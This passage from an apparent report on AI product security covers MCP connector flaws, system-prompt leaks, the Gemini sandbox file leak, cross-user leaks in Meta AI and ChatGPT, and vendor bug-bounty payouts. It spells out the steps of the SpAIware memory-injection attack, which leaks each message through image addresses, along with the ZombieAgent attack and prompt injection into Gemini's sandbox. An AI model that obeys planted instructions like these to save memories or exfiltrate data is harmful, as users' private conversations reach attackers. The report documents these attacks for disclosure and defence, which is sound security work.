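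Other flaws broke the separation between users of a shared system. The security company Corgea describes one in Obot, a platform companies can use to share MCP servers among their staff. An administrator might connect a server to the personnel system, using a stored token that can read and change everything there, and restrict the server to two employees. Obot hid such a server from everyone else's menus, and one check correctly identified who had permission. But a second check, meant for Obot's web interface, wrongly granted access, so a basic user who knew the server's ID could reach it. The flaw did not involve the model, but the stored token made it worse because the personnel system would have accepted the intruder's requests as coming from an authorized account.

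### Flaws in shared libraries

Few companies write the code for a connector from scratch, so a mistake in a shared library can appear in many products at once. FastMCP is a popular library for building MCP servers. Vulners' *CVE-2026-27124 FastMCP* reports that before version 3.2.0, its OAuth code did not verify consent when the user came back from the login system. A company that relied on FastMCP for OAuth would have inherited this mistake. Obsidian had found the same kind of mistake at Square, and the protocol's guidance already warned against it.

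The official libraries had flaws as well. *Two Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's MCP SDK Enable OAuth Token Theft* (Waizel, Aviv and colleagues, 2025) described two in Anthropic's software kit for MCP, one of which exposed tokens. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported another in the Python kit. A malicious MCP server could redirect the OAuth exchange and collect credentials from a user's legitimate software, the reverse of the Square case. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 contain the fix, but users get it only when the makers of their assistant or agent update their copy of the kit.

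### Alt Security and the attack on Mittwald

By late 2026, researchers were finding connector flaws faster than the makers could fix them. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported on 25 November that the security company Alt Security had found dozens of flaws. Five were public and had been fixed. One was the missing audience check in the AWS server, which Alt Security had used to carry out unauthorized operations in a test account. AWS thanked the researcher, Yuval Elbar, in its notice. Three were in a tool that connects assistants to code repositories, and they could expose private code and login details, depending on how a company had set up the tool. The fifth, in the open-source agent platform Ruflo, could expose private networks in some configurations. Many of the flaws Alt Security had reported privately were still unfixed.

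Alt Security began with human researchers and then used an AI testing tool it calls Peter. Elbar said the automated search took three days. Attackers can run the same kind of search, and some of the flaws are obvious. Others had already found one in Ruflo that received the maximum severity score of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that Ruflo's default setup let anyone on the network run commands through its MCP server without logging in.

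In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found the same flaw in the MCP servers of five organizations, including the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city. The flaw, server-side request forgery, lets an attacker make a server fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly, such as one inside the organization's network.

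In at least one case, a criminal found a flaw before a researcher could report it. The German web host Mittwald offered an MCP server so that customers could manage their websites through an AI assistant. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker found a flaw in the server, read the session tokens of customers who had used it and compromised 56 of their projects. As in the attacks on ChatGPT accounts, the attacker could use the stolen tokens instead of passwords. Mittwald believes that the attacker used AI tools, but its only evidence is the timing of entries in its logs.

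### Who has to fix a connector, and who pays?

The headline on Matthews's article blames "Anthropic tech", but the five public flaws were in other developers' software, and the researchers did not breach Anthropic's systems. Alt Security's co-founder Noa Hen said the flaws came mainly from how developers had implemented MCP rather than from the protocol. That is fair for the AWS server, whose developers left out a standard check, but less fair for Square's, because the protocol had relied on a kind of registration that about 4% of login systems supported, and companies that wanted a connector had to improvise.

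Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and nobody has owned it as a product since. The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 made OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of the OAuth standard, compulsory. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), citing an analysis by the network company Akamai, reports that the revision also left more of the security work to the developers of connectors. For example, MCP servers no longer have to store a user's progress through a task. The user's software can store it and send it back with each request, but an attacker may be able to alter it on the way without being detected if the server doesn't check it. Kale, who builds such systems, warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that companies'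 network security tools cannot detect some of the resulting attacks.

The table lists the main cases by whose software had to change.

| Case | Whose software had to change | Fix | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing an attacker's plugin | OpenAI's | By March 2024 | Unknown |
| AskTheCode | PluginLab's, shared by several plugins | By March 2024 | Unknown |
| Charts by Kesem AI | The plugin maker's | By March 2024 | Unknown |
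| Email theft through Zapier | Zapier's; OpenAI could also have acted | Confirmation step, 2023 | Unknown |
| Chat with Code | The plugin maker's | OpenAI removed the plugin | Unknown |
| Square's MCP server | Square's | September 2025, new registrations only | Duplicate report |
| FastMCP | A shared library | Version 3.2.0 | Unknown |
| MCP kit for Python | A shared library | Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 | Unknown |
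| AWS API MCP Server, audience check | AWS's | Version 1.6.0 | Unknown; AWS thanked the finder |
| Amazon MQ connector | AWS's | Version 2.0.24 | Unknown |
| Obot | Obot's | Unknown | Unknown |

No payment is on record for any of these flaws, although some finders may have been paid privately. One possible reason is that a company normally pays for flaws in its own products. An assistant's vendor therefore has little reason to reward a report about someone else's connector, and a volunteer library may have no budget for rewards. Security companies such as Salt, Obsidian and Alt Security can still profit from the publicity. An independent researcher may have no one to pay them for finding a flaw in a shared library, even if the report protects more users than one about a single chat page.

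## What have leaks of system prompts, memories and other users' data shown?

An assistant can leak private information even when it isn't connected to another service. The harm depends largely on whose information it is. Most programs pay nothing for a copy of a system prompt, which belongs to the vendor. A false entry in a user's memories can leak that person's conversations until someone deletes it. The most serious leaks show one customer's text to another. A flaw in Meta AI made this possible until January 2025. Two researchers believed that OpenAI's models had also done this, but it was hard to establish whether the text they saw came from a real person.

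### System prompts

A model can repeat its system prompt because the prompt is part of the text it reads, and telling the model to keep it secret doesn't reliably prevent this. In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer put a secret passphrase in a system prompt for Google's Gemini Pro and told the model not to reveal it. SC Media reports that two techniques got the model to leak its instructions anyway.

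Microsoft (2023) listed prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, but only if the attacker could be confident enough that the extracted text was accurate. Its severity depended on how confidential the prompt was. By December 2024, Microsoft had grouped "supposedly" leaked prompts with hallucinations, which are plausible statements that a model has made up. In a later severity guide, Microsoft no longer treats system prompt extraction as a vulnerability.

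A model asked for its system prompt may invent one. A finder can check by repeating the request in several new conversations. If the same long text comes back each time, it is probably real, since an invented prompt would usually vary.

Other programs have different rules on prompt leaks. OpenAI's 2024 rules excluded the content of prompts and answers unless it had a further security impact that staff could verify. OpenAI has since opened its Safety Bug Bounty to flaws that expose its proprietary information, but the announcement doesn't mention system prompts, so it is unclear whether they count. 0DIN, a bounty program for flaws in AI models, accepts prompt extraction because some developers treat their prompts as proprietary, but it rates the severity as low.

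A leaked prompt can still help an attacker by revealing which tools and safeguards the assistant has. Radware's ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT worked better once the researchers knew the name of the tool that opened web addresses. But a vendor can pay for the finished attack without paying for every piece of information used in it. Vendors also cannot permanently fix prompt leaks, because the model has to read the prompt to follow it.

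The case for paying a bounty is much stronger when the prompt contains a real secret, which was the only kind of prompt leak that Google's 2023 criteria accepted. Suppose a hotel puts its database password in the system prompt of a booking assistant. Any guest who extracts the prompt may be able to read other guests' bookings. The hotel should change the password and move it to the software that carries out the model's requests, where the model cannot read it. Software should also enforce rules that protect money or data. If the prompt tells the model never to offer more than a 10% discount, the booking software should refuse a larger one. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives these leaks their own entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*.

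### Internal files in Gemini's sandbox

Outsiders cannot always tell what a vendor considers secret. In 2024, Google invited researchers to bugSWAT, a live bug-hunting event in Las Vegas, and gave them a preview of new Gemini features. *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) describes what Roni Carta and Justin Gardner found in the sandbox where Gemini ran Python code.

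An escape from the sandbox could have earned $100,000, but a member of Google's security team suggested looking for data inside it instead. Gemini's web page let users edit the code before running it, so the researchers did not need to trick the model. They wrote a program that listed the sandbox's files and found a 579-megabyte file. The sandbox could not reach outside servers, and it froze when they tried to print the whole file, so they printed it as encoded text in pieces of about 10 megabytes and reassembled them on their own computer.

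The file contained folders from google3, Google's internal code repository, including code that Gemini used to call services such as Google Flights. Google's security team had approved the code for public exposure well before the launch, although it looked like a serious leak and included a string for detecting attempts to copy it.

The real leak was in the same file, which contained definitions of the data formats that Google's security systems use, along with the categories in which Google classifies user data. Google's build process automatically adds such definitions when a program might need them to enforce internal rules, though this program did not need them. The definitions contained no user data, but the researchers reported them because they knew that Google treats them as highly confidential.

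Carta and Gardner also tried prompt injection. When Gemini planned a task itself, it could run code in a sandbox connected to other Google services. Planted instructions sometimes gave the researchers access to what appeared to be such a sandbox. They hoped to use it to read files on Google's internal systems, but Google's staff checked and found that the necessary function was not available there.

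Google gave the pair the event's Most Valuable Hacker award, partly for the leaked definitions. Carta does not say how much Google paid for the finding or how it fixed the build. The finding was conventional, since the researchers ran their own code and the files were there regardless of what the model did.

### How a false memory keeps leaking

A memory is a short note, such as "prefers vegetarian recipes". ChatGPT saves it by calling a tool, and the software adds saved notes to the prompt in later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how Johann Rehberger used this tool to make an image leak permanent:

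1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page or document that contains planted text.
2. The text tells ChatGPT to save a memory. The memory is an instruction to add an image from the attacker's server to every answer, with the user's latest message in the image's address.
3. The user starts a new conversation about something else, and the software puts the memory into the prompt.
4. ChatGPT follows the instruction, the app loads the invisible image, and the attacker's server records the message.

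The user has to open the malicious page only once. After that, every new conversation leaks to the attacker, including ChatGPT's replies.

The attack worked in ChatGPT's Mac app because the app didn't check image addresses. OpenAI had started doing so in its web app in December 2023, and Rehberger had warned that each of its other apps would need the same check, but the Mac and Android apps came out in 2024 without it.

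Rehberger reported the false memories in May 2024, before connecting them to the image leak. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June, Rehberger sent a demonstration of the whole attack, and in September OpenAI fixed the Mac app in version 1.2024.247. Rehberger doesn't say whether OpenAI paid a bounty.

OpenAI's first decision was consistent with its rule against reports about what a model says. But a saved memory also changes the user's account and affects conversations that the attacker never sees. Google's rules handle this better. According to SecurityWeek, Google's AI program covers attacks that lead to the "persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment", which describes a planted memory well.

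The September fix stopped the app from sending data out through images, but a web page could still plant memories. An attacker could use planted memories to spread false information or promote a scam, and could steal data again if they found another way to send it out. Rehberger advised users to check their stored memories regularly and delete any they did not recognize. Users can also turn memory off or use temporary chats, which don't use it.

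In 2025, Radware found another way to get data out of ChatGPT, using its memory in one version of the ZombieAgent attack. Radware hid legitimate-looking instructions in a file, and when the victim shared the file with ChatGPT, ChatGPT saved the instructions to its memory. From then on, it carried out the attacker's task before answering any question. In the demonstration, that task was to leak sensitive data, as in Tenable's HackedGPT attack.

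OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) states that data theft occurred before OpenAI's fix. However, the entry is labeled AI-generated, and Radware's own account describes a demonstration.

OpenAI's December 2025 limit on links again blocked only a way of sending data out. To stop attackers from planting memories, OpenAI would have to control what ChatGPT may save. For example, the app could ask the user to approve any new memory in a conversation that includes text from a web page or file. This would interrupt people who want ChatGPT to remember something from a document, but they would see an attacker's instruction before it took effect.

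### Strangers' prompts in Meta AI

In December 2024, Sandeep Hodkasia, the founder of the security company AppSecure, found that Meta AI would hand over other people's image prompts. The assistant could create a picture from a description and then edit it on request. Sandeep (2025), in *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts*, explains that each edit request included a number identifying the set of pictures. A simplified request, with an invented number, would look like this:

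```
edit_picture   picture_set=5501   instruction="make the car red"
```

Hodkasia intercepted a request to Meta's server and replaced a number in it with one belonging to another user. The server returned that user's original prompt and the pictures made from it. An attacker could get such numbers from shared links, or guess them because they followed a predictable pattern.

The server had checked that the person was logged in but not that the pictures belonged to them. This flaw, which security researchers call an insecure direct object reference, is common on ordinary websites. To fix it, the server should check who owns a picture before returning it. Longer, random numbers would be harder to guess, but they would not protect pictures whose numbers appeared in shared links.

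Hodkasia reported the flaw on 26 December 2024. Meta released a temporary fix on 24 January 2025 and a permanent one on 24 April. Meta paid $10,000, and AppSecure reports a further $4,550 for related issues. Meta found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw.

AppSecure's press release describes the exposed material as private conversations with the assistant, while Meta's statement to Hodkasia mentions only prompts and AI-generated media. Meta's narrower description fits the demonstration, which used the picture editor and did not open anyone's full chat history. Image prompts can still be very personal, and people who type them into a private chat don't expect strangers to read them.

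### Leaked text or invented text?

Hodkasia's instructions use two accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. A tester who controls both knows exactly which text a leak should return, so a match leaves little doubt. A leak is harder to prove when text appears unexpectedly in a model's answer, because a model can make up a convincing private document.

A report to OpenAI on 29 May 2025 shows how convincingly a model's output can resemble leaked user data. A pseudonymous researcher sent long audio files to OpenAI's transcription service and received text unrelated to the recordings. The text came in several languages and resembled answers to other people's questions. One response was a financial analysis of a little-known company in Kazakhstan. When the researcher asked ChatGPT for the same analysis without web search, it replied that it did not have the figures. The researcher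 concluded that the analysis must have come from another user's conversation.

The researcher received an automatic reply, heard nothing more for weeks, and published a warning on 15 July. OpenAI's security staff responded the next day. They explained that when a recording exceeded a certain limit, a bug discarded all of it and gave the model an empty input. The model then picked a likely first word at random and kept adding likely words until it had written a complete answer, even though it had received no question.

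The researcher accepted this explanation and apologized. The company was real, but many of the figures were suspiciously round and did not match public filings. ChatGPT's failure to produce the analysis on request had proved little, because a model may give no figures in one conversation and make them up in another. OpenAI fixed the bug. The researcher had reported it by email because they objected to the bounty program's disclosure terms, and there is no record of a payment.

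Google faced a similar question about its Gemini service for developers. hCaptcha's *Verifying Security Issues in Generative AI APIs* (2026) describes how researchers deliberately triggered an error and received what looked like another programmer's notebook, with code, results and comments. They had sent nothing about programming, so the model had not just continued their topic. They searched the web for distinctive passages from the output and found no match, which made it less likely that the model was repeating training data.

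The notebook's contents, however, suggested that it was not real. It loaded a module that does not exist, and it showed results from a program after an error that should have stopped the program. One step would have needed about 47 gigabytes of memory, more than most personal computers have, yet the notebook showed it succeeding. Real notebooks can contain contradictions like these when people edit the code after running it, so hCaptcha could not rule out a leak. Google failed to reproduce the behavior and concluded that the text might be a hallucination, and there is no record of a payment.

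Some finders treat realistic detail as proof of a leak. *Training Data Vomit* (2026), a post about Gemini in Google Search, disputes another judgment that the output was hallucinated, arguing that models do not invent working application code. This argument is weak because people use models every day to write new code. The post also suggests that the model was repeating its training data, which is possible but would be a different kind of leak. In 2023, Google accepted reports of that kind only if the recovered text was sensitive and not public.

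### The $2,000 ChatGPT report

The second disputed OpenAI case ended with a payment. *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes how the researcher Adam Uzonyi was using ChatGPT normally and received what appeared to be a stranger's medical records. Uzonyi had not planted any text and was not trying to attack the service, although the title of the report on Bugcrowd calls the incident a prompt injection.

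Bugcrowd's log shows that the first report was closed as "Not reproducible" and a related one as a duplicate. Uzonyi then filed a third, marked urgent. The first report was reopened after an internal review confirmed a technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the issue, rated it P1 (Bugcrowd's highest priority) and paid $2,000. The record became public in August 2026.

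Uzonyi's summary is inconsistent about whether OpenAI confirmed that the text was another user's real data. Uzonyi first writes that OpenAI confirmed this, but later writes that it did not, or even confirm that the text contained personal or health information. The later statement is more credible because it agrees with OpenAI's message in the log, which describes only output that "appeared to contain" sensitive information.

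Uzonyi suggests two ways real data could have crossed between accounts. To save computing time, AI services often store the work a model has done on one prompt and reuse it for another that begins the same way. If the software confused two users' stored work, the model could have continued from the wrong person's text. Alternatively, ChatGPT might have searched an index of uploaded files without limiting the search to the user's own files. Both are plausible, but Uzonyi had no access to OpenAI's systems and tested neither. A bug like the one in the transcription service, which gave the model an empty input, would also fit the public record.

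### What would settle the question

When a model's answer appears to contain a stranger's document, the best evidence of where it came from is the vendor's record of the exact text the model received. If the document was in that text, the software leaked it. If it wasn't, the model either invented it or repeated it from training data. The vendor should also compare the answer the model wrote with the one the user received, because a faulty cache can deliver someone else's answer.

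Vendors can also search their records for the document itself. hCaptcha points out that a company may store users' prompts in full or only as hashes. Vendors can search full copies for any distinctive sentence, but a hash of a whole prompt is much less useful because it won't match if only part of the prompt leaked.

If the flaw is repeatable, an outsider can run a cleaner test by putting a random string of 20 letters into one account and trying to make it appear in another. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so the model could not plausibly guess the right one. Microsoft encouraged researchers to create a few test accounts for this purpose. The test is of little use for a flaw that occurs only in narrow conditions, because the string may never appear even if the leak is real.

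Without access to the vendor's records, a finder can only look for signs that the text was invented, such as contradictions or figures that do not match public sources. Consistent details do not prove that it is real. Finders also have good reason not to investigate someone who may be a real patient. OpenAI's 2024 rules told them to stop testing if they found other people's data, report it at once and delete every copy. These rules protect the people concerned but leave the finder without evidence if the company later calls the text a hallucination.

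Uzonyi therefore proposes that any report that a product exposed another person's data should go to someone with access to the logs before the company closes it. This rule is sensible even though many of these reports will be false alarms, because the first reviewers could not reproduce Uzonyi's finding and only an internal review confirmed the flaw.

The payment shows that OpenAI accepted the report as valid and worth rewarding. It does not establish whose text Uzonyi saw, because a company may also pay for a bug that makes a model produce alarming nonsense. The P1 rating suggests that OpenAI took the possibility of a real leak seriously. The sum is weak evidence that it did not, since OpenAI was already offering up to $6,500 for typical flaws in 2024. A CVE would have been more informative, because OpenAI does not assign them to hallucinations, but Uzonyi mentions none. In the Meta case,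 the $10,000 payment is less informative than the accompanying statement, in which Meta confirmed that an attacker could have read other users' prompts.

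## How much have vendors paid for AI findings?

Google paid about $890,000 for AI findings in 2025, roughly 5% of the $17.1 million it paid for all flaws, according to heise online's *Google*. No comparable figure is public for any other large vendor. Microsoft pays more in total than Google and has twice held a hacking contest on AI and cloud services, but neither it nor Meta separates AI payments from the rest. Counts and averages are public for OpenAI, but no total is, and none of these figures are public for Anthropic.

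### Google's AI payments

Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that Google had received more than 140 reports about generative AI since October 2023 and paid over $50,000 for them, or about $360 per report received. About one in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that across Google's bug bounty programs. If Google paid for exactly the reports that led to a change, the average reward was about $2,100.

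Many of the researchers had been looking for jailbreaks, which Google's rules excluded. Other reports failed because staff could not reproduce the behavior, even when the finder sent a clear screen recording. Staff could not tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the attack worked about once in a hundred attempts. An attack with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of failing every time in 100 attempts.

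In its review of 2024, Google reported higher totals of over 150 reports and over $55,000 in payments. It also described a separate live event on products built on language models, where researchers submitted 35 reports and earned more than $87,000. Google listed Johann Rehberger's image leak in Bard among the issues from that event, so it probably paid for that report, although the amount is still unknown. Rehberger sent the report in September 2023, so some of the event's findings date from before 2024.

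Most of Google's 2025 payments for AI findings came from two sources. A live event on AI in Tokyo in April paid over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The dedicated AI program that opened in October paid $390,000 according to heise online, or $350,000 according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. Both articles give $890,000 as the AI total for the year, which leaves about $100,000 to $140,000 for all other AI rewards. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the whole $890,000 to the dedicated program, but this is probably a mistake, since the program was less than three months old at the end of the year.

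An earlier figure is harder to reconcile with these. SecurityWeek reported that when Google opened the program, it said researchers had earned more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products. Adding what the new program paid by the end of the year brings the total since 2023 to about $780,000 or $820,000, which is less than the $890,000 for 2025 alone.

Some of the missing money may have gone through other programs. Google added rewards for flaws in AI features to its Chrome program in 2025, and researchers found ways past the Android lock screen through Gemini. Google may also have paid for older AI reports after October without counting them under the new program. But the $430,000 looks low even for its date, because the Tokyo rewards and the $55,000 from the first year total $455,000. Google may have left out some live-event rewards or tallied them before it had finished paying.

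Google's AI rewards in 2025 were about 16 times the $55,000 in the 2024 review, or about six times that amount plus the rewards from the earlier live event. The increase doesn't show how many more flaws researchers found, because Google also held the Tokyo event and revised its reward rules that year, and the number of AI reports it received is not on record.

AI was still a fairly small part of Google's bounty spending. According to SecurityWeek, Google paid over $3.7 million for flaws in Chrome, over $3.5 million for cloud services and over $2.9 million for Android and Google's devices. It paid more for AI reports than for reports on open-source software ($327,000) or for non-AI reports to its abuse program ($482,000).

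### What live events paid

At a live event, a vendor invites selected researchers to attack chosen products over a short period, often with its own engineers present. These events provide some of the best figures on AI rewards because vendors usually publish both the number of reports and the total paid. The averages below are the total paid divided by the number of reports, rounded to the nearest $100.

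| Event | Focus | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, event in its 2024 review | Language-model products | 35 | Over $87,000 | $2,500 |
| Google, Tokyo, April 2025 | AI | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | $5,700 |
| Google, Sunnyvale, June 2025 | Cloud | 130 | $1.6 million | $12,300 |
| Google, Las Vegas, August 2025 | Not stated | 77 | $380,000 | $4,900 |
| Google, Mexico City, October 2025 | AI, Android, cloud and others | 107 | $566,000 | $5,300 |
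| Microsoft, Zero Day Quest 2025 | Copilot and cloud | Over 600 | Over $1.6 million | $2,700 |
| Microsoft, Zero Day Quest 2026 | Cloud and AI | Nearly 700 | $2.3 million | $3,300 |
| Meta, Johannesburg, 2024 | Not stated | Over 100 | Over $320,000 | $3,200 |

Reports at Google's cloud event in Sunnyvale earned more than twice as much on average as reports at its AI event in Tokyo. The other two events in 2025 had averages slightly below Tokyo's, so Sunnyvale was the unusual one, and the gap is not good evidence that AI flaws are less serious. Google's maximum rewards also differ, so two equally harmful flaws could earn very different amounts. In 2024, Google set its top reward for a cloud flaw at $151,515. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event* gives a maximum of $20,000 for the AI program that opened in October 2025.

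Researchers also earn much more per report at live events than through ordinary submissions. Google's cloud program processed 1,774 reports in 2025 and paid about $3.5 million in rewards, or about $2,000 per report, a sixth of the Sunnyvale average. The gap exists partly because Google invites researchers with proven skill to its live events, and partly because the 1,774 reports include some that earned nothing.

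Average payouts depend on whether the count includes rejected reports. The average for Zero Day Quest 2025 was $2,700 per submission, while Microsoft's average over the year that included it was about $11,600 per eligible report. The contest's count includes submissions that Microsoft rejected, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean its flaws were minor. Google describes the 70-plus Tokyo reports as "filed", while heise online and TechRadar call them valid. If those were only the valid reports and researchers filed others that Google rejected, the average per submission was lower than $5,700.

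The totals can also grow after an event ends, as staff finish assessing the reports. SecurityWeek put the rewards from the Mexico City event at $458,000 for 107 reports by 38 researchers. Google later gave a total of $566,000 for the same reports, which raised the average per report from $4,300 to $5,300.

Totals are misleading mainly because a few large rewards can account for much of them. One finding that Google listed from its language-model event is titled "We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000". If that title is accurate, one team received more than half of the event's $87,000. Fuller figures are available for the first day of OpenAI's program, for which Pringle found 14 rewards totaling $18,025. Without the largest, $6,500, their average falls from $1,287.50 to about $890, which is still well above what most of the flaws earned. Researchers could better judge what to expect from the median,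 the middle amount when rewards are ordered by size, but the vendors' reviews give totals instead.

### Microsoft's totals

Microsoft (2023) reported $13.8 million in rewards to more than 345 researchers from July 2022 to June 2023. The total rose to $16.6 million the next year and $17 million the year after, while the number of researchers hardly changed.

Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports from 562 researchers in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record $17 million in bounties over the last 12 months* (2025) reports $17 million for 1,469 eligible reports the year before. The number of eligible reports grew by 72% and total payouts by about 18%, so the average reward per report fell from about $11,600 to $7,900. The average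 per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $35,000. The largest single reward was $200,000 in both years.

eSecurity Planet suggests that researchers using AI tools had sent in more of the simpler flaws. A change in Microsoft's rules is another possible cause. Until then, each Microsoft bounty covered a defined list of products. In December 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that all its online services would be in scope by default, including new ones from the day of their release. It also began to reward flaws in some open-source and third-party software.

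The new rules can explain only part of the fall. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, they brought in more than 300 additional reports and $800,000 in rewards, or about $2,700 per report. Without those reports and rewards, the 2026 average would be about $8,600, still a quarter below the year before. A larger number of simple flaws could explain the rest.

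None of these totals includes an AI breakdown. Microsoft's reviews for 2024 and 2025 name AI as an important area of research but give no amount for it, and press accounts of the 2026 figures don't give one either. Outsiders can't work out the amount from the name of the program that paid, because some AI rewards come from programs other than the Copilot bounty. For example, the program for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, Microsoft's business software, added a category of AI awards in the year to June 2025, according to that year's review.

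Microsoft's Zero Day Quest contest provides the closest available figures for AI payouts. *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) describes a contest on Copilot and cloud services in which the company offered up to $4 million and awarded just over $1.6 million. For 2026 it offered up to $5 million, according to SecurityWeek, and awarded $2.3 million. The annual totals already include both awards.

The contest money can't all be counted as payment for AI findings. SC Media's *Microsoft awards $2.3 million in Zero Day Quest hacking contest* gives examples of what researchers found in 2026: exposed credentials, server-side request forgery, and ways for one customer to reach another's data. All of these can occur in a cloud service without AI. After the 2025 contest, Microsoft also kept a bonus that doubles every Copilot bounty, so even a separate Copilot total would partly reflect how eager the company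 was to attract researchers.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Most of OpenAI's rewards have been small. By mid-June 2023, two months after the program opened, OpenAI had accepted 50 flaws, about one for every 90 researchers who had signed up, and paid an average of about $786 for each, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. It had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the program's Bugcrowd page showed 417 by spring 2026, so OpenAI had rewarded about as many reports in one year as in the previous two.

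The average payment over the latest three months was $590.95, while OpenAI advertised a maximum of $100,000. The payments described in earlier sections were unusually large by comparison. Hacktron's $5,000 for the Atlas browser flaw was more than eight times the average, the $6,500 for the "wildcard" account takeover was 11 times the average, and Uzonyi's $2,000 for the apparent leak of medical records was more than three times the average.

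OpenAI's total is not public, but it can be roughly estimated from the number of rewards. If rewards averaged between $591 and $786 over the whole period, 417 rewards would total between $246,000 and $328,000. The real total could be considerably higher, because neither average covers the time between the two periods they describe, and a single maximum reward would add $100,000. Not all of the money would be for AI findings as Google defines them, since the program also covers ordinary flaws in OpenAI's websites. The separate Safety Bug Bounty had paid for two reports, at an average of $500, when Quinn wrote about its launch.

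Future averages will not be comparable with these. Pogorelec reports that in November 2026 OpenAI raised its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws, more than quadrupling their midpoints on average. The new ranges apply to reports already awaiting a decision, and OpenAI is topping up rewards from the 30 days before the announcement. The average could therefore rise severalfold starting in October 2026, even if researchers keep finding the same kinds of flaws.

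Anthropic's payments are known only from individual cases, such as the $100 it paid Guan and the unknown amounts it paid Novee's researcher. Its jailbreak program, which has a $35,000 maximum, may have paid much more. Finders in that program don't publish their rewards because Anthropic requires a non-disclosure agreement, but the company could still publish a yearly total without identifying anyone.

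### Meta and Salesforce

Meta reported receiving nearly 10,000 bug bounty reports in 2024 and paying rewards for nearly 600 of them (*Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024*, 2025). For 2025, it reported around 13,000 submissions and rewards for almost 800 (Meta, 2025). Meta therefore paid for about 6% of reports in both years, while the average reward rose from about $3,800 to $5,000.

Meta opened its bounty program to generative AI in 2023, and a year later it clarified that it would accept reports showing how to extract training data from its models. It says it received "several impactful reports" on its AI tools in 2024 but gives no number or amount. The three findings it highlighted for 2025 concerned WhatsApp and its Quest headsets. Meta paid Hodkasia $10,000 for the exposed Meta AI prompts, at least twice its average reward in either year.

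Salesforce, which sells the Agentforce assistant, paid more in bounties in 2025 than in any previous year. It reports paying over $6.2 million, with a highest single reward of $60,000, but doesn't say how much of the money was for flaws in its AI agents.

### Comparing vendors and years

A blank cell means that no figure is on record. "Reports rewarded" includes those that Microsoft calls eligible and those that OpenAI accepted in 2023.

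| Vendor | Period | Total paid | AI amount | Reports received | Reports rewarded | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2023 | $10 million | | | | 632 |
| Google, AI reports only | October 2023 to December 2024 | | Over $50,000 | Over 140 | | |
| Google | 2024 | $11.8 million | | | | 660 |
| Google | 2025 | $17.1 million | $890,000 | | | 747 |
| Microsoft | Year to mid-2023 | $13.8 million | | | | Over 345 |
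| Microsoft | Year to June 2024 | $16.6 million | | | | 343 |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | $17 million | | | 1,469 | 344 |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2026 | Over $20 million | | | 2,531 | 562 |
| OpenAI | April to mid-June 2023 | | | | 50 | |
| OpenAI | April 2023 to March 2025 | | | | 209 | |
| OpenAI | April 2023 to spring 2026 | | | | 417 | |
| Meta | 2024 | Over $2.3 million | | Nearly 10,000 | Nearly 600 | Nearly 200 |
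| Meta | 2025, to late November | Over $4 million | | Around 13,000 | Almost 800 | |
| Salesforce | 2025 | Over $6.2 million | | Over 4,000 | | 696 |

Google's totals for 2023 and 2024 and its researcher counts come from heise online. Rows for the same year do not always cover the same months. Google reports by calendar year, Microsoft reports by its own bounty year, and Meta published its 2025 figures on 26 November, before the year ended. The OpenAI rows overlap because each count starts from the program's opening.

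A company's total reflects its range of products more than its AI. Microsoft's $20 million covers Windows, the Edge browser, the Xbox and the Azure cloud as well as Copilot. A company with a blank in the AI column may still have paid for AI findings, as Meta did when it rewarded Hodkasia.

Vendors also fund outside research into AI flaws through grants. By March 2025, OpenAI's grant program had funded 28 projects, on subjects including prompt injection. Brown and Jaycox wrote that Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, so a researcher could be paid to study a flaw that would have earned nothing as a bounty report.

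## What share of findings is specific to AI?

AI findings accounted for about 5% of Google's bounty payments in 2025, yet more than half of the 39 well-documented flaws classified below would not have worked without a language model. These figures are compatible because the first covers all of Google's bounties, including those for flaws in browsers, phones and cloud servers. AI's share would be small even if every flaw in Google's chatbots depended on the model. Determining how many flaws in AI products need a model requires examining how each one worked.

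### AI's share of bounty money

Only Google and HackerOne have published enough to calculate a share. HackerOne's sums for the earlier year are estimates calculated from the growth rates it reported a year later.

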